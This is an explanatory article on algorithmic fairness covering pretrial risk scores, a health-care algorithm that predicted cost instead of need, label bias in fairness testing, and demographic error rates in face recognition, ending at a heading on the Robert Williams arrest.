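Risk scores predict outcomes only moderately well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, whose AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. Accuracy also varies by place and group. Policy Research Associates' *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) found that in this South Dakota county, the score for missing court barely separated people who appeared from people who didn't. Both scores were better at predicting outcomes for white people than for Native American people.

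### Two randomised trials

In Dane County, Wisconsin, the trial ran from the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019. Clerks calculated the PSA in every case. The commissioner, the court official in charge of the first hearing, received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them only if the case number ended in an even digit. Either way, the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and could hear from the lawyers.

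The Utah trial covered four counties and assigned defendants instead of cases, so a person arrested twice stayed in the same group. Judges held no hearings and decided from a file with the charges, the officer's account, any criminal history they chose to look up and, for half the defendants, the PSA.

The table's counts for Dane County's first year come from *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), and its counts and rates for Utah come from *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026). The differences and their 95% intervals are calculated from those figures. Each interval gives the approximate range of true effects compatible with the data.

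| | Without PSA | With PSA | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County (1,891 people): no cash bail | 74.8% | 74.4% | −0.4 (−4.3 to +3.5) |
| Dane County: new arrest | 28.0% | 27.3% | −0.7 (−4.7 to +3.4) |
| Utah (9,855 people): no cash bail | 18.3% | 23.6% | +5.3 (+3.7 to +6.9) |
| Utah: new arrest within two years | 16.2% | 17.1% | +0.8 (−0.6 to +2.3) |

In Dane County, some decisions moved in opposite directions, which the average does not show. In the final results, reported in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) found that commissioners who saw the PSA shifted modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 for new criminal activity, 45% were released on a signature, with no money to pay, when the commissioner saw the PSA, compared with 58% when the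 commissioner did not. People with low scores tended to get easier terms when the commissioner saw the PSA.

None of this measurably changed what happened afterwards. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it, and there was no statistically significant change in missed court dates, violent arrests, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. Griffin and colleagues conclude that the PSA "simply had no effect", which is a little too strong. Their summary gives no confidence intervals. The full trial randomised cases for only two and a half times as long as the first-year data cover, so its margin of error on new arrests is probably still two or three percentage points either way. A large effect is unlikely, but a small one in either direction is possible.

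In the early data, the share of women released without cash bail rose from 79% to 84% with the PSA, while the share of men fell from 74% to 72%. The gap between the sexes grew by nearly 7 points, but the 95% interval is −2 to +15, so the increase could easily be due to chance. Among men, the gap between white and non-white defendants was 4.5 points without the PSA and 3.3 with it.

Griffin and colleagues suggest that the null result likely arose because the scores separated risky defendants from safe ones poorly and because bail itself had little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave if released on a signature but behave if they had to post a small cash bail. For everyone else, the choice made no difference, so even perfect predictions couldn't have helped much.

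Utah's judges had much more room to change, because they were far harsher than the PSA, which recommended release without cash bail for about two thirds of defendants. Judges released only 20% of these defendants without cash bail when they didn't see the PSA's recommendation, and 28% when they did, a rise of about 8 points (6 to 10). Even when they saw the recommendation, they still imposed cash bail on the other 72%. The published counts don't show how many of those people stayed in jail because they couldn't pay, or whether the PSA's effect differed by race.

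Both trials may understate the effect of the PSA, because the same judges handled cases with and without it. A judge who learns from the printouts that old convictions matter less than recent ones may apply that lesson in cases without a printout too, which would shrink the measured difference. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations with Dane County's data to examine how a trial's design can change its estimate of the effect on judges.

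### Kentucky and Virginia

Trials that last two or three years can miss slower changes. Kentucky made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011, using an earlier tool than the PSA. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases from the state. At first, judges substantially changed the kind of bail they set, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Over the following years, judges gradually returned to their old habits. The lasting gains were small at best, though supporters had hoped the scores would reduce the number of people in jail with no loss of public safety. After accounting for regional differences in trends, Stevenson found that the scores had no effect on racial disparities in detention.

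Virginia's courts began using risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s. The state wanted to keep many low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) measured how the scores affected sentences by comparing people just above and just below the cut-off for a recommendation. These people have almost the same risk, so a jump in sentences at the cut-off is good evidence that the recommendation caused it. Nonviolent offenders just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Even so, fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative to incarceration got one.

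Stevenson and Doleac then compared people eligible for scoring with people who weren't, before and after the change. For nonviolent offenders, the overall rate of incarceration didn't change. Judges lengthened sentences for people with high scores and shortened them for people with low scores. This should have reduced reoffending if the scores had improved judges' assessment of risk, but they found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

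Part of the explanation is that judges also wanted to be lenient with young defendants. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so their scores are high, but judges traditionally show them mercy because they consider them less to blame. After courts adopted the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. It would have risen by 15 if judges had followed every recommendation. A researcher who looks only at predictions would count this leniency as thousands of mistakes, although the judges may have known the risk.

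Black defendants also had higher scores on average. Stevenson and Doleac found no increase in racial disparities across the state, though their estimates can't rule out a moderate increase in the disparity in sentence length. Disparities increased in the courts where the scores had the most influence, partly because judges there sentenced Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

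The state intended risk scores to lengthen sentences for sex offenders, and its rules allowed scores to be used only to permit longer sentences, but sentences for this group fell on average. One possible reason is that a judge who gives a lenient sentence can deflect political criticism by pointing to a low score if the person later reoffends.

In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations, and found that incarceration would have fallen but young defendants would have received harsher sentences.

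### Are the overrides any good?

A high override rate is a good sign if judges are acting on relevant information that the score leaves out. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this with bail decisions. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to dramatic recent events.

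Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 140 of them (20%) miss court or are arrested again. Suppose also that if the court had released the 700 defendants with the lowest risk scores, only 119 (17%) would have done so. The judge's overrides would then have made outcomes worse with the same number of people in jail. This is hard to measure in practice because the judge detained some of the 700 lowest-scoring defendants, so no one can observe what they would have done if released. This is known as the selective labels problem.

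The researchers estimate the missing outcomes from defendants whom other judges released. If a court assigns cases more or less at random, defendants with a score of 4 are similar whichever judge they get. When a lenient judge releases 95% of them, the researchers can see the outcomes for nearly the whole group and extrapolate to the remaining 5%. They can then estimate how often all defendants with each score would get into trouble if released, and so how the algorithm would have done at any judge's release rate. The estimate depends on the assignment being close to random and the extrapolation being about right.

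*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) found that the PSA didn't make the bail decisions of Dane County's commissioners more accurate, and that its recommendations alone would generally have done worse than the commissioners, with or without its help. This is compatible with the more favorable findings of Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, because an algorithm can rank people well and still give bad recommendations if its threshold is badly chosen. Their comparison let the algorithm release exactly as many people as each judge did, which tests only how well it ranks them. The Dane County study evaluated the PSA's actual recommendations, which Imai and colleagues had already found might be unnecessarily severe unless the county put a very high weight on preventing new crimes.

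Utah's figures also suggest that judges have information the recommendation leaves out. Among people whom the PSA would have recommended for release, and whose judge didn't see the PSA, 9.8% of those released without cash bail had a new arrest, compared with 14.0% of those given cash bail. But a recommendation is less detailed than a score, and the judges may simply have noticed who had the longer criminal record.

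### Scoring the effect of a decision

A risk score estimates what will happen if the defendant is released without bail. The judge also needs to know whether bail would change that outcome, which even an accurate score doesn't show. In *Triage Score*, Imai and colleagues propose scoring the outcome both with and without bail.

Two invented defendants, Carl and Denise, each have a 40% chance of a new arrest if released without bail. Cash bail would make Carl more careful, but Denise would spend a week in jail while finding the money, lose her job and become more likely to steal. In this example, a new arrest counts as a harm of 1 and the burden of cash bail as a harm of 0.2.

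| | Carl | Denise |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of new arrest without bail | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of new arrest with cash bail | 10% | 50% |
| Expected cost without bail | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Expected cost with cash bail | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70 |

A risk score treats Carl and Denise identically, whereas a triage score would favour bail for Carl and release for Denise. The proposal also lets a court account for regret by treating bail as worse when the person would not have committed a crime anyway than when bail prevented one.

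Nobody can observe the same person both with and without bail, so the estimates must come from comparing similar people whom judges treated differently. This works only if the researchers know everything that influenced both the judge's choice and the outcome. That is plausible in Utah, where judges worked from files that the researchers could also read, but much less so where the judge meets the defendant. Imai and colleagues used the idea of a triage score to compare Utah's decisions with and without the PSA, but they haven't built a score for courts to use. Which decisions did better depended on how heavily the researchers penalized bail, new arrests and regret.

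Someone in jail can't be arrested for a new crime outside it, so cash bail will look most effective for people too poor to pay it. A court that used the same cost of bail for everyone, as the Utah analysis does, could recommend bail for defendants because they are poor. The framework allows different costs for different people, but somebody would have to set them. If Griffin and colleagues are right that only about 5% of people in Dane County respond to bail, few defendants there are like Carl.

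### The judge as a safeguard

Judges sometimes protect people from a risk score, as in Virginia, where they spared many young defendants the sentences that the tool recommended, for a reason that even a more accurate score would not have captured. But judges who are free to show mercy can also show it unevenly. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) compared judges who often follow recommendations with judges who seldom do. Racial gaps in detention were smaller where judges followed the recommendations more often, and the projections suggest that the less compliant judges could release more people without affecting public safety.

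Judges are also badly placed to catch some errors. A commissioner in Dane County could see from the printout that an old conviction had raised someone's score, and discount it. But a judge in Pennington County couldn't learn from one person's printout that the scores work less well for Native Americans, because finding that out requires analysing hundreds of cases.

The rules that accompany a risk score may matter more than the score itself. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* describes how Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, introduced the assessment in 2014 along with other policy changes. The county released more defendants, with no increase in missed court dates or new charges. It already used another risk score, so switching tools may have contributed little to these results.

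The trials measure the effect of giving judges a score. They can't show how much protection a judge provides, because a judge made the final decision in every case. To measure that directly, a court would have to let the recommendation take effect without a judge in some randomly chosen cases, perhaps starting with automatic release for people with the lowest scores.

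## A health programme that predicted cost instead of need

Nobody can check a recidivism score against a full record of crimes, because none exists. Hospitals, however, keep diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings as well as bills, so a researcher who suspects that a score was trained on the wrong outcome can compare the score with other outcomes. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) did this with a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. They found that Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score.

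### The score and the programme

By industry estimates, US health systems and insurers apply scores of this type to about 200 million people a year. The study examined Impact Pro, a UnitedHealth Group product, according to GovTech. Health systems use such scores to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals want to give them to the patients who will benefit most. They assume these are the patients with the greatest health needs.

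The researchers obtained records from a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015. The records covered 6,079 patients who described themselves as Black and 43,539 who described themselves as white, all insured. Counting each patient once per year gives about 100,000 patient-years, 12% of them from Black patients.

The algorithm scored each patient using a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctor, who looked at their records and considered whether the programme would help.

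### Right about cost, wrong about illness

The score predicted spending well. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost nearly the same, so the score was calibrated for cost, but it was not calibrated for illness.

| Patients with the same score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
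| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The number of conditions is a crude measure of health, so the researchers also looked at test results. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Based on earlier studies of diabetes, the difference in blood sugar control alone implied a 30% difference in the risk of death.

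The mismatch comes from differences in spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients. Among patients with the same specific illnesses, the gap was $1,144. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore give a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick white patient, and predicting cost more accurately won't correct this.

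The overall averages would not have revealed this. Black patients in the sample cost more on average than white patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they had more illnesses (1.9 against 1.2). An analyst who looked only at those averages might have worried that the score favoured Black patients.

The money also went on different kinds of care. Black patients had fewer specialist visits and operations, and more emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests that they were getting care late. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of it can't be the reason. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other possible reasons, such as the difficulty of getting to a clinic or taking time off work, mistrust of the health system, and doctors who treat Black patients differently. They cite a randomised trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was Black. They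 can't tell from their data how much each reason contributes.

### A formal statement of label bias

Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, give a definition that separates a bad label from a bad model. Let Y be the target (health need), L the label (cost), X the inputs and A the patient's group. Write E[L | X, A] for the average label among people with those inputs in that group. This is the best prediction of the label that anyone could make from this information. Call it s. The label is biased if

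E[Y | s, A = a] ≠ E[Y | s, A = b]

Even a perfect forecaster of cost would give the same score to people from two groups whose average needs differ, so the problem is not an error in the forecast.

A simpler model helps to explain why leaving out race was not enough. Suppose that each patient's recorded cost is what they would have cost with a typical white patient's access to care, plus an error B. For white patients B is zero, and for Black patients it is −$1,800. The best prediction of recorded cost from the inputs is then

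E[L | X] = E[Y | X] + E[B | X]

The second term depends on how strongly the inputs suggest that a patient is Black. The model lowers its prediction by $1,260 for a patient whose claims make it 70% likely that they are Black, and by $90 for one whose claims make it 5% likely. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) derives a more general result for models that score applications, which tend to inherit more of the label's bias when their inputs reveal more about group membership.

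Giving the model race as an input makes this worse. Mhasawade and colleagues tried it on a synthetic copy of the hospital's data that Obermeyer's team had released. Their race-blind cost model was somewhat miscalibrated, with white patients costing more than Black patients at the same score. Adding race corrected this at the 55th percentile but widened the gap in chronic conditions, so anyone checking only costs would have seen an improvement.

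This is the reverse of the lending audit by Coots and colleagues, where adding race and gender corrected the model's errors. Adding race can also help in medicine. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* describes a risk model that relied on family history, which medical records capture less completely for Black patients. Among the half of patients with the highest predicted risk, including race raised the Black share from 66.1% to 74.4%. Race helped that model compensate for a faulty input, whereas a model trained on a faulty label uses race to reproduce the label's errors.

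### What the simulation assumes

Black patients made up 17.7% of the people who scored above the 97th percentile. In the study's best-known result, the researchers used a simulation to estimate that this share would be 46.5% if there were no racial gap in health among patients with the same score.

The researchers reached this number by simulating swaps between patients. If a white patient just above the cut-off has two chronic conditions and a Black patient just below it has six, the simulation gives the place to the Black patient. It repeats this with the next pair and stops when the white patient about to lose a place is as sick as the Black patient about to gain one.

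This treats the number of conditions as the measure of need, so two mild illnesses count for more than one severe one. It also uses the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which aren't known when a score is calculated in advance. The swaps go in only one direction, so a fairly healthy Black patient above the cut-off keeps their place even if a sicker white patient is below it. The 46.5% figure therefore conveys the size of the disparity well, but it's a poor forecast of whom a better algorithm would choose.

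### Retraining on other labels

The retraining experiment gives a more realistic answer. The researchers trained three new models on two thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. All three used the same method, left out race, and differed only in the label. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

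| Label | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the group. The chronic-conditions model was worse at predicting total spending, since the patients it chose accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%, but they accounted for about 40% more of the illness.

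For a hospital that runs the programme to save money, the column for avoidable costs matters most. Care management saves money by preventing emergencies, but it increases spending on things like primary care. On avoidable costs, the chronic-conditions model did almost as well as the total-cost model (18.2% against 18.7%), and the avoidable-cost model did better than both. So even a hospital with no interest in fairness had little reason to predict total cost.

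The developer's choice to predict cost wasn't unusual, though. Claims data record cost precisely, and in 2016 the Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

### What the doctors corrected

Like the judges who received the PSA, the hospital's doctors could depart from the score. Along with the score, the hospital showed them information from each patient's health records and insurance claims.

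They corrected very little. Of the patients enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had filled the same places at random from patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level of the score would have produced a group that was 26.9% Black and accounted for 6.4% of all active chronic conditions in the sample, compared with 3.3% for the patients actually enrolled.

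The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, because enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as which practice a patient attended, and on other things the researchers couldn't observe. Doctors also received referrals only for patients above the 55th percentile, so the process never prompted them to consider sick patients whose low spending had put them below that threshold.

### The manufacturer's new label

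The researchers contacted the manufacturer after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients.

The two sides then worked together to replace the label, future cost, with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. They kept the inputs and the training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Some of that improvement was to be expected, because the new label included health and the test also measured health. Still, the result shows that a company can make a large difference by changing the label while keeping its existing algorithm.

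In 2019, the researchers were working unpaid with the company on a version it could release. It is unclear whether customers ever received one. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth in October 2019, telling it to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. As Fierce Healthcare reported in *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, UnitedHealth said it appreciated the researchers' validation that "the cost model was highly predictive of cost". That was true, but the bias arose because the model predicted cost instead of need.

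### Cost labels in 2026

Nobody has counted how many health systems still select patients by predicted cost, but evidence from California suggests that the practice continues. The state's Department of Health Care Services (DHCS) runs Medi-Cal, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, through managed care plans, which have mostly chosen their own risk tools. DHCS's *RSST Transparency Executive Summary* lists "a narrow focus on cost or utilization" among the current problems with how those plans identify risk.

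California has responded with a law and a new algorithm. The state's *Welfare and Institutions Code* requires the programme's risk algorithms to consider how ill people are relative to the care they use, as well as factors "beyond cost and historical utilization". DHCS's *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2026) describes the replacement, which was trained on the records of more than 15 million people. Separate models predict bad health events, housing insecurity and underuse of care for adults and children. The underuse models identify people with a known health risk who are likely to miss the care recommended for it. A cost model would tend to give these people low scores because their care costs little. In the first version, underuse is a major reason adults are placed in the high-risk tier.

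According to DHCS's *About RSST*, plans must start using the new tiers on 1 January 2027. The department intends the tiers to support the plans' existing tools, not replace them, so plans may well keep using cost-based scores.

Spending is also the outcome predicted in Medicare Advantage, where an algorithm sets payments to private plans that cover older and disabled Americans. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* puts the programme at more than $450 billion a year and proposes adjusting the algorithm to meet fairer spending targets. Cost is a more defensible label here because the purpose is to set a payment. But if a group has received too little care in the past, a payment based on its past spending will be too low to correct the shortfall.

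### When the fairness test uses the same label

Developers usually check a model for fairness by measuring its errors against the label it was trained on, so a biased label can make the check give the wrong answer. Suppose that 100 Black patients and 100 white patients need a care programme, but the label records the need of all the white patients and only 60 of the Black patients. A model that reproduced the label perfectly would appear to make no errors in either group, and so to satisfy equalized odds, while missing 40 Black patients. A better model that found all 200 patients would appear to make 40 false positives, all for Black patients.

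Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, studied this problem by creating the bias themselves. They started with datasets of real student records, ranging from 532 to 7,632 students, in which the two sexes passed at nearly the same rate. They treated these results as the truth, then added bias to copies of the data in two ways.

To create label bias, they subtracted points from the male students' marks, with some random noise, before applying the pass mark, so some men who had passed now counted as failures. To create selection bias, they removed students from the data without changing the marks. They removed men at random in one version, mostly men with low marks in another, and men who had passed and women who had failed in the harshest. They increased each bias in steps and trained models on the biased data, with and without eight standard methods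 for correcting unfairness. They then tested every model on both the biased and the original versions of the same test cases.

Label bias harmed the models more than selection bias did. Removing men at random made almost no difference beyond shrinking the dataset. The other kinds of selection also had little effect when there was plenty of data and the inputs predicted the results well.

Label bias also distorted the measured accuracy and equalized odds gap, but not demographic parity, which doesn't use labels. Selection bias distorted every measure, though generally by less. For example, when the missing men were mostly those with low marks, a model looked closer to demographic parity on the biased data if it actually favoured women.

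Testing against the spoiled results could even reverse the ranking of the repair methods. When the records of a science and technology course contained label bias, the two methods that did best against the true results looked poor against the spoiled ones. Three others looked good against the spoiled results but lost a great deal of accuracy against the true ones. These included the equalized-odds adjustment by Hardt and colleagues and deleting sex from the inputs, although deleting sex worked well in many of the other experiments.

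Several repairs improved both fairness and accuracy when Legast and colleagues measured them against the true results. This supports the argument in the COMPAS debate that a loss of accuracy measured against a biased label may not be a real loss. But the experiment was set up so that the sexes truly performed alike, so any repair that moved the groups closer together had a good chance of moving them closer to the truth. Groups of patients often differ in how ill they are, so the finding may not carry over to health care.

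That difference is also why demographic parity would not have helped the hospital, even though label bias can't distort it. The score put about 4.5% of Black patient-years and 2.8% of white ones above the enrolment threshold, so a test of demographic parity would have shown a bias in favour of Black patients. A test of calibration for cost would have shown hardly any bias.

Labels can mislead a fairness test even when prejudice and unequal access play no part. *False Confidence* (2026) examined software that outlines the bones of the neck in MRI scans. Experts had drawn some of the reference outlines, and a model trained on the experts' work had drawn the rest. New software trained on the same expert outlines produced outlines closer to the machine-made ones than to the experts'. Testing against the machine-made outlines overstated the new software's performance by about 8 points on a measure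 of overlap, and could change whether a gap between groups was statistically significant. The evidence comes from one institution and one type of scan.

### How to choose a label

Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of label perhaps the most important decision in building a prediction algorithm. Their study suggests that developers can approach it by writing down what the programme is for, listing the recorded outcomes that might represent that purpose, training a model on each one and comparing the people selected. The choice hardly matters if the models select nearly the same people. But if one group's share doubles, as it did here, somebody has to decide which label is closest to the purpose, and that takes knowledge of medicine as well as statistics.

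The developer can then take patients with the same score and compare groups on health measures that the model was not trained to predict. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* offers a statistic, based on how learnable each group's data are, that is meant to help with this before a model goes into use. Among high-risk patients, the statistic differed clearly between Black and white patients when the label was total cost, and the difference disappeared when the label was chronic conditions. But among lower-risk patients it differed by race whichever label the researchers used, so it would not have settled the choice of label for all patients.

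All of these checks need a trustworthy second measure. Mhasawade and colleagues acknowledge that their method can identify a biased label only if at least one unbiased label is available, and they assume that the count of chronic conditions is unbiased. Others have tried to do without a second measure. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), for example, looks for label bias by checking where a model's predictions disagree with the labels. The method works less well for systematic errors, which matter most, because the model can learn them and its predictions then agree with the labels.

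The objection to predicting illness instead of cost is that illness is recorded only when a patient sees a doctor. The records of someone with undiagnosed diabetes show one chronic condition fewer than the person has. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that medical data suffer from underdiagnosis and unequal access to care, and describes some measurement bias as inevitable. Blood test results depend less on a doctor's judgement, but they too exist only for people who were tested.

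The chronic-conditions label may also be biased, because Black patients may be underdiagnosed, but this is a weak reason to keep using cost. If they are underdiagnosed, the true gap at the enrolment threshold was probably wider than the measured 4.8 conditions for Black patients against 3.8 for White patients, and the case against the cost label is stronger than the study could show. Cost can also understate the needs of patients who have a diagnosis but go without an operation or a specialist.

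A health system could get a better check by examining a random sample of its members, including those who rarely visit a doctor. This would be expensive, but the sample could be fairly small if it were used only for testing. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* similarly recommends saving scarce, high-quality data about disadvantaged groups for evaluating models instead of training them. Legast and colleagues found that this can work well if the remaining training data are good enough.

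California's new models still depend entirely on insurance claims and eligibility records. The state checks whether they identify a similar share of the bad outcomes in each group, to within 20% of the statewide figure, but it can count only the outcomes that appear in those records. Many older and disabled members get most of their care through Medicare, whose claims the state didn't have, so the models would have wrongly classified them as going without care. The department knew whose records were missing and could leave those members out of the underuse models. Missed diagnoses are harder to handle because the records don't show who has an undiagnosed illness.

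## Face recognition: error rates by group and use by police

Face recognition is easier to test than a health score because a tester can know in advance whether two photos show the same person. Label bias is therefore not the main problem. Error rates still differ between groups, partly because of the faces that developers train and test on, and the harm depends heavily on what police do with the results.

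### Three tasks

Software can do three things with a face. It can estimate traits such as sex or age, check whether two photos show the same person, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it, or search for one face in a large gallery, as police do with a picture of an unknown suspect. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the first task analysis and the other two recognition, and tests them separately. Software that mistakes a woman for a man may still be good at telling her apart from other women, yet people often cite error rates for analysis in arguments about gallery searches.

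Face recognition software works in much the same way whether it is checking a person's identity or searching for a match. It turns each photo into a list of numbers, compares two lists and produces a similarity score. A score above a set threshold counts as a match. A false negative occurs when the software fails to link two photos of the same person, and a false positive occurs when it links photos of different people. On a phone, a false negative inconveniences the owner and a false positive lets a stranger in. In a police search, a false positive gives officers the name of somebody who may have had nothing to do with the crime.

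### Gender Shades

The best-known study of the first task is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). It tested three commercial products, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guessed a person's sex from a photo. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard test set, IJB-A, and 86.2% of another, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They classified each face as darker or lighter on a scale that dermatologists use.

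Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results the next year in *Actionable Auditing*.

| | Error rate, everyone (2017) | Lighter-skinned men (2017) | Darker-skinned women (2017) | Darker-skinned women (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

An overall error rate can hide a high error rate for a small group. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people in IJB-A. If IBM's product had been tested on that mix of people and its error rate for each group had stayed the same, its overall error rate would have been about 5%, instead of the 12% it had on the balanced set. Errors on darker-skinned women would have contributed only 1.5 percentage points to that total.

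A face recognition model can make more errors on a group with few training examples partly because fitting reduces the total error across all the examples. If a group supplies 4% of them, improving accuracy on that group lowers the total only slightly. A developer who then tests the model on a similar mix of faces will see a low overall error rate and have no reason to look further.

Buolamwini and Gebru couldn't see the companies' training data, so their study doesn't prove that this is what happened. The speed of the repair suggests the cause was at least fixable, and Microsoft said it had expanded and revised its training data. But all three companies knew about the benchmark by the second test and could have tuned their products to it. Raji and Buolamwini tested two companies that the first study hadn't named. Amazon's product misclassified 31% of the darker-skinned women and Kairos's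 misclassified 23%, so the publicity seems to have led mainly the named companies to improve their products.

### NIST's tests of recognition

In 2019, NIST published a much larger study of the other two tasks. It tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photos of 8.5 million people, taken from visa applications, border crossings, immigration applications and US police mugshots.

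False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three. False positive rates often differed by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. In the international photos, false positive rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Women had higher rates than men in most comparisons, and children and the elderly had higher rates than people of other ages. However, many algorithms from Chinese developers had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, and a few of the most accurate search algorithms showed no detectable difference in false positives.

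The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* responds that most of these rates were low in absolute terms. Only four of 116 algorithms tested on US mugshots had a false match rate above 1% for any racial group or either sex. This argument is reasonable for a passport gate, which compares a traveller with one photo. But searching a gallery of a million photos at a rate of 1% would produce 10,000 wrong matches.

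Progress since 2019 has been uneven. False negatives have become much rarer. NIST describes "broad durable gains" between 2017 and 2026 in the false rejection rate of one American developer, Rank One Computing, at a fixed and very strict false match rate. False positives have also fallen, at least for some developers. Between 2018 and 2024, the German company Cognitec reduced its false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

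The ratio between groups can still be very large. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, an ongoing comparison of algorithms for one-to-one checks, was last updated in March 2025. For the top-performing system at that date, false positives were 358 times as common among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, according to a Federation of American Scientists figure cited in CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026). This compares extremes of age, sex and region at once, and the ratio doesn't show how common the errors are. If the men's rate were one in 100 million, the women's would be about one in 280,000. Whether that matters depends on how many comparisons the software makes.

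### Why search multiplies errors

Suppose a police force searches a gallery of one million photos for a man who isn't in it. At the chosen threshold, one comparison in 100,000 (0.001%) gives a false match. The software makes a million comparisons, so the search returns about ten wrong candidates. Even at this low error rate, nearly every such search would wrongly match several innocent people.

If one group's false match rate is ten times higher at the same threshold, and the whole gallery consists of that group, the search returns about 100 wrong candidates. Real galleries are mixed, and most false matches are between people of the same sex and ethnicity. In the next example, group B makes up a tenth of the gallery, and false matches between the groups are rare enough to ignore.

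| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Photos in the gallery | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| False match rate per comparison | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Wrong candidates in a search for someone from this group | 9 | 10 |
| Chance that 1,000 such searches return a given innocent person | 1% | 10% |

The two lists are about equally long, so an officer running the searches would notice nothing unusual. But an innocent person in group B is ten times as likely to appear on a list as an innocent person in group A. The people at risk are those whose photos are in the gallery, and in a police database most of them have been arrested before.

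The force could give group B a stricter threshold, much as the equalized-odds adjustment does. But the software would first have to estimate an unknown person's ethnicity from a photo, and the force would miss more real matches in group B.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

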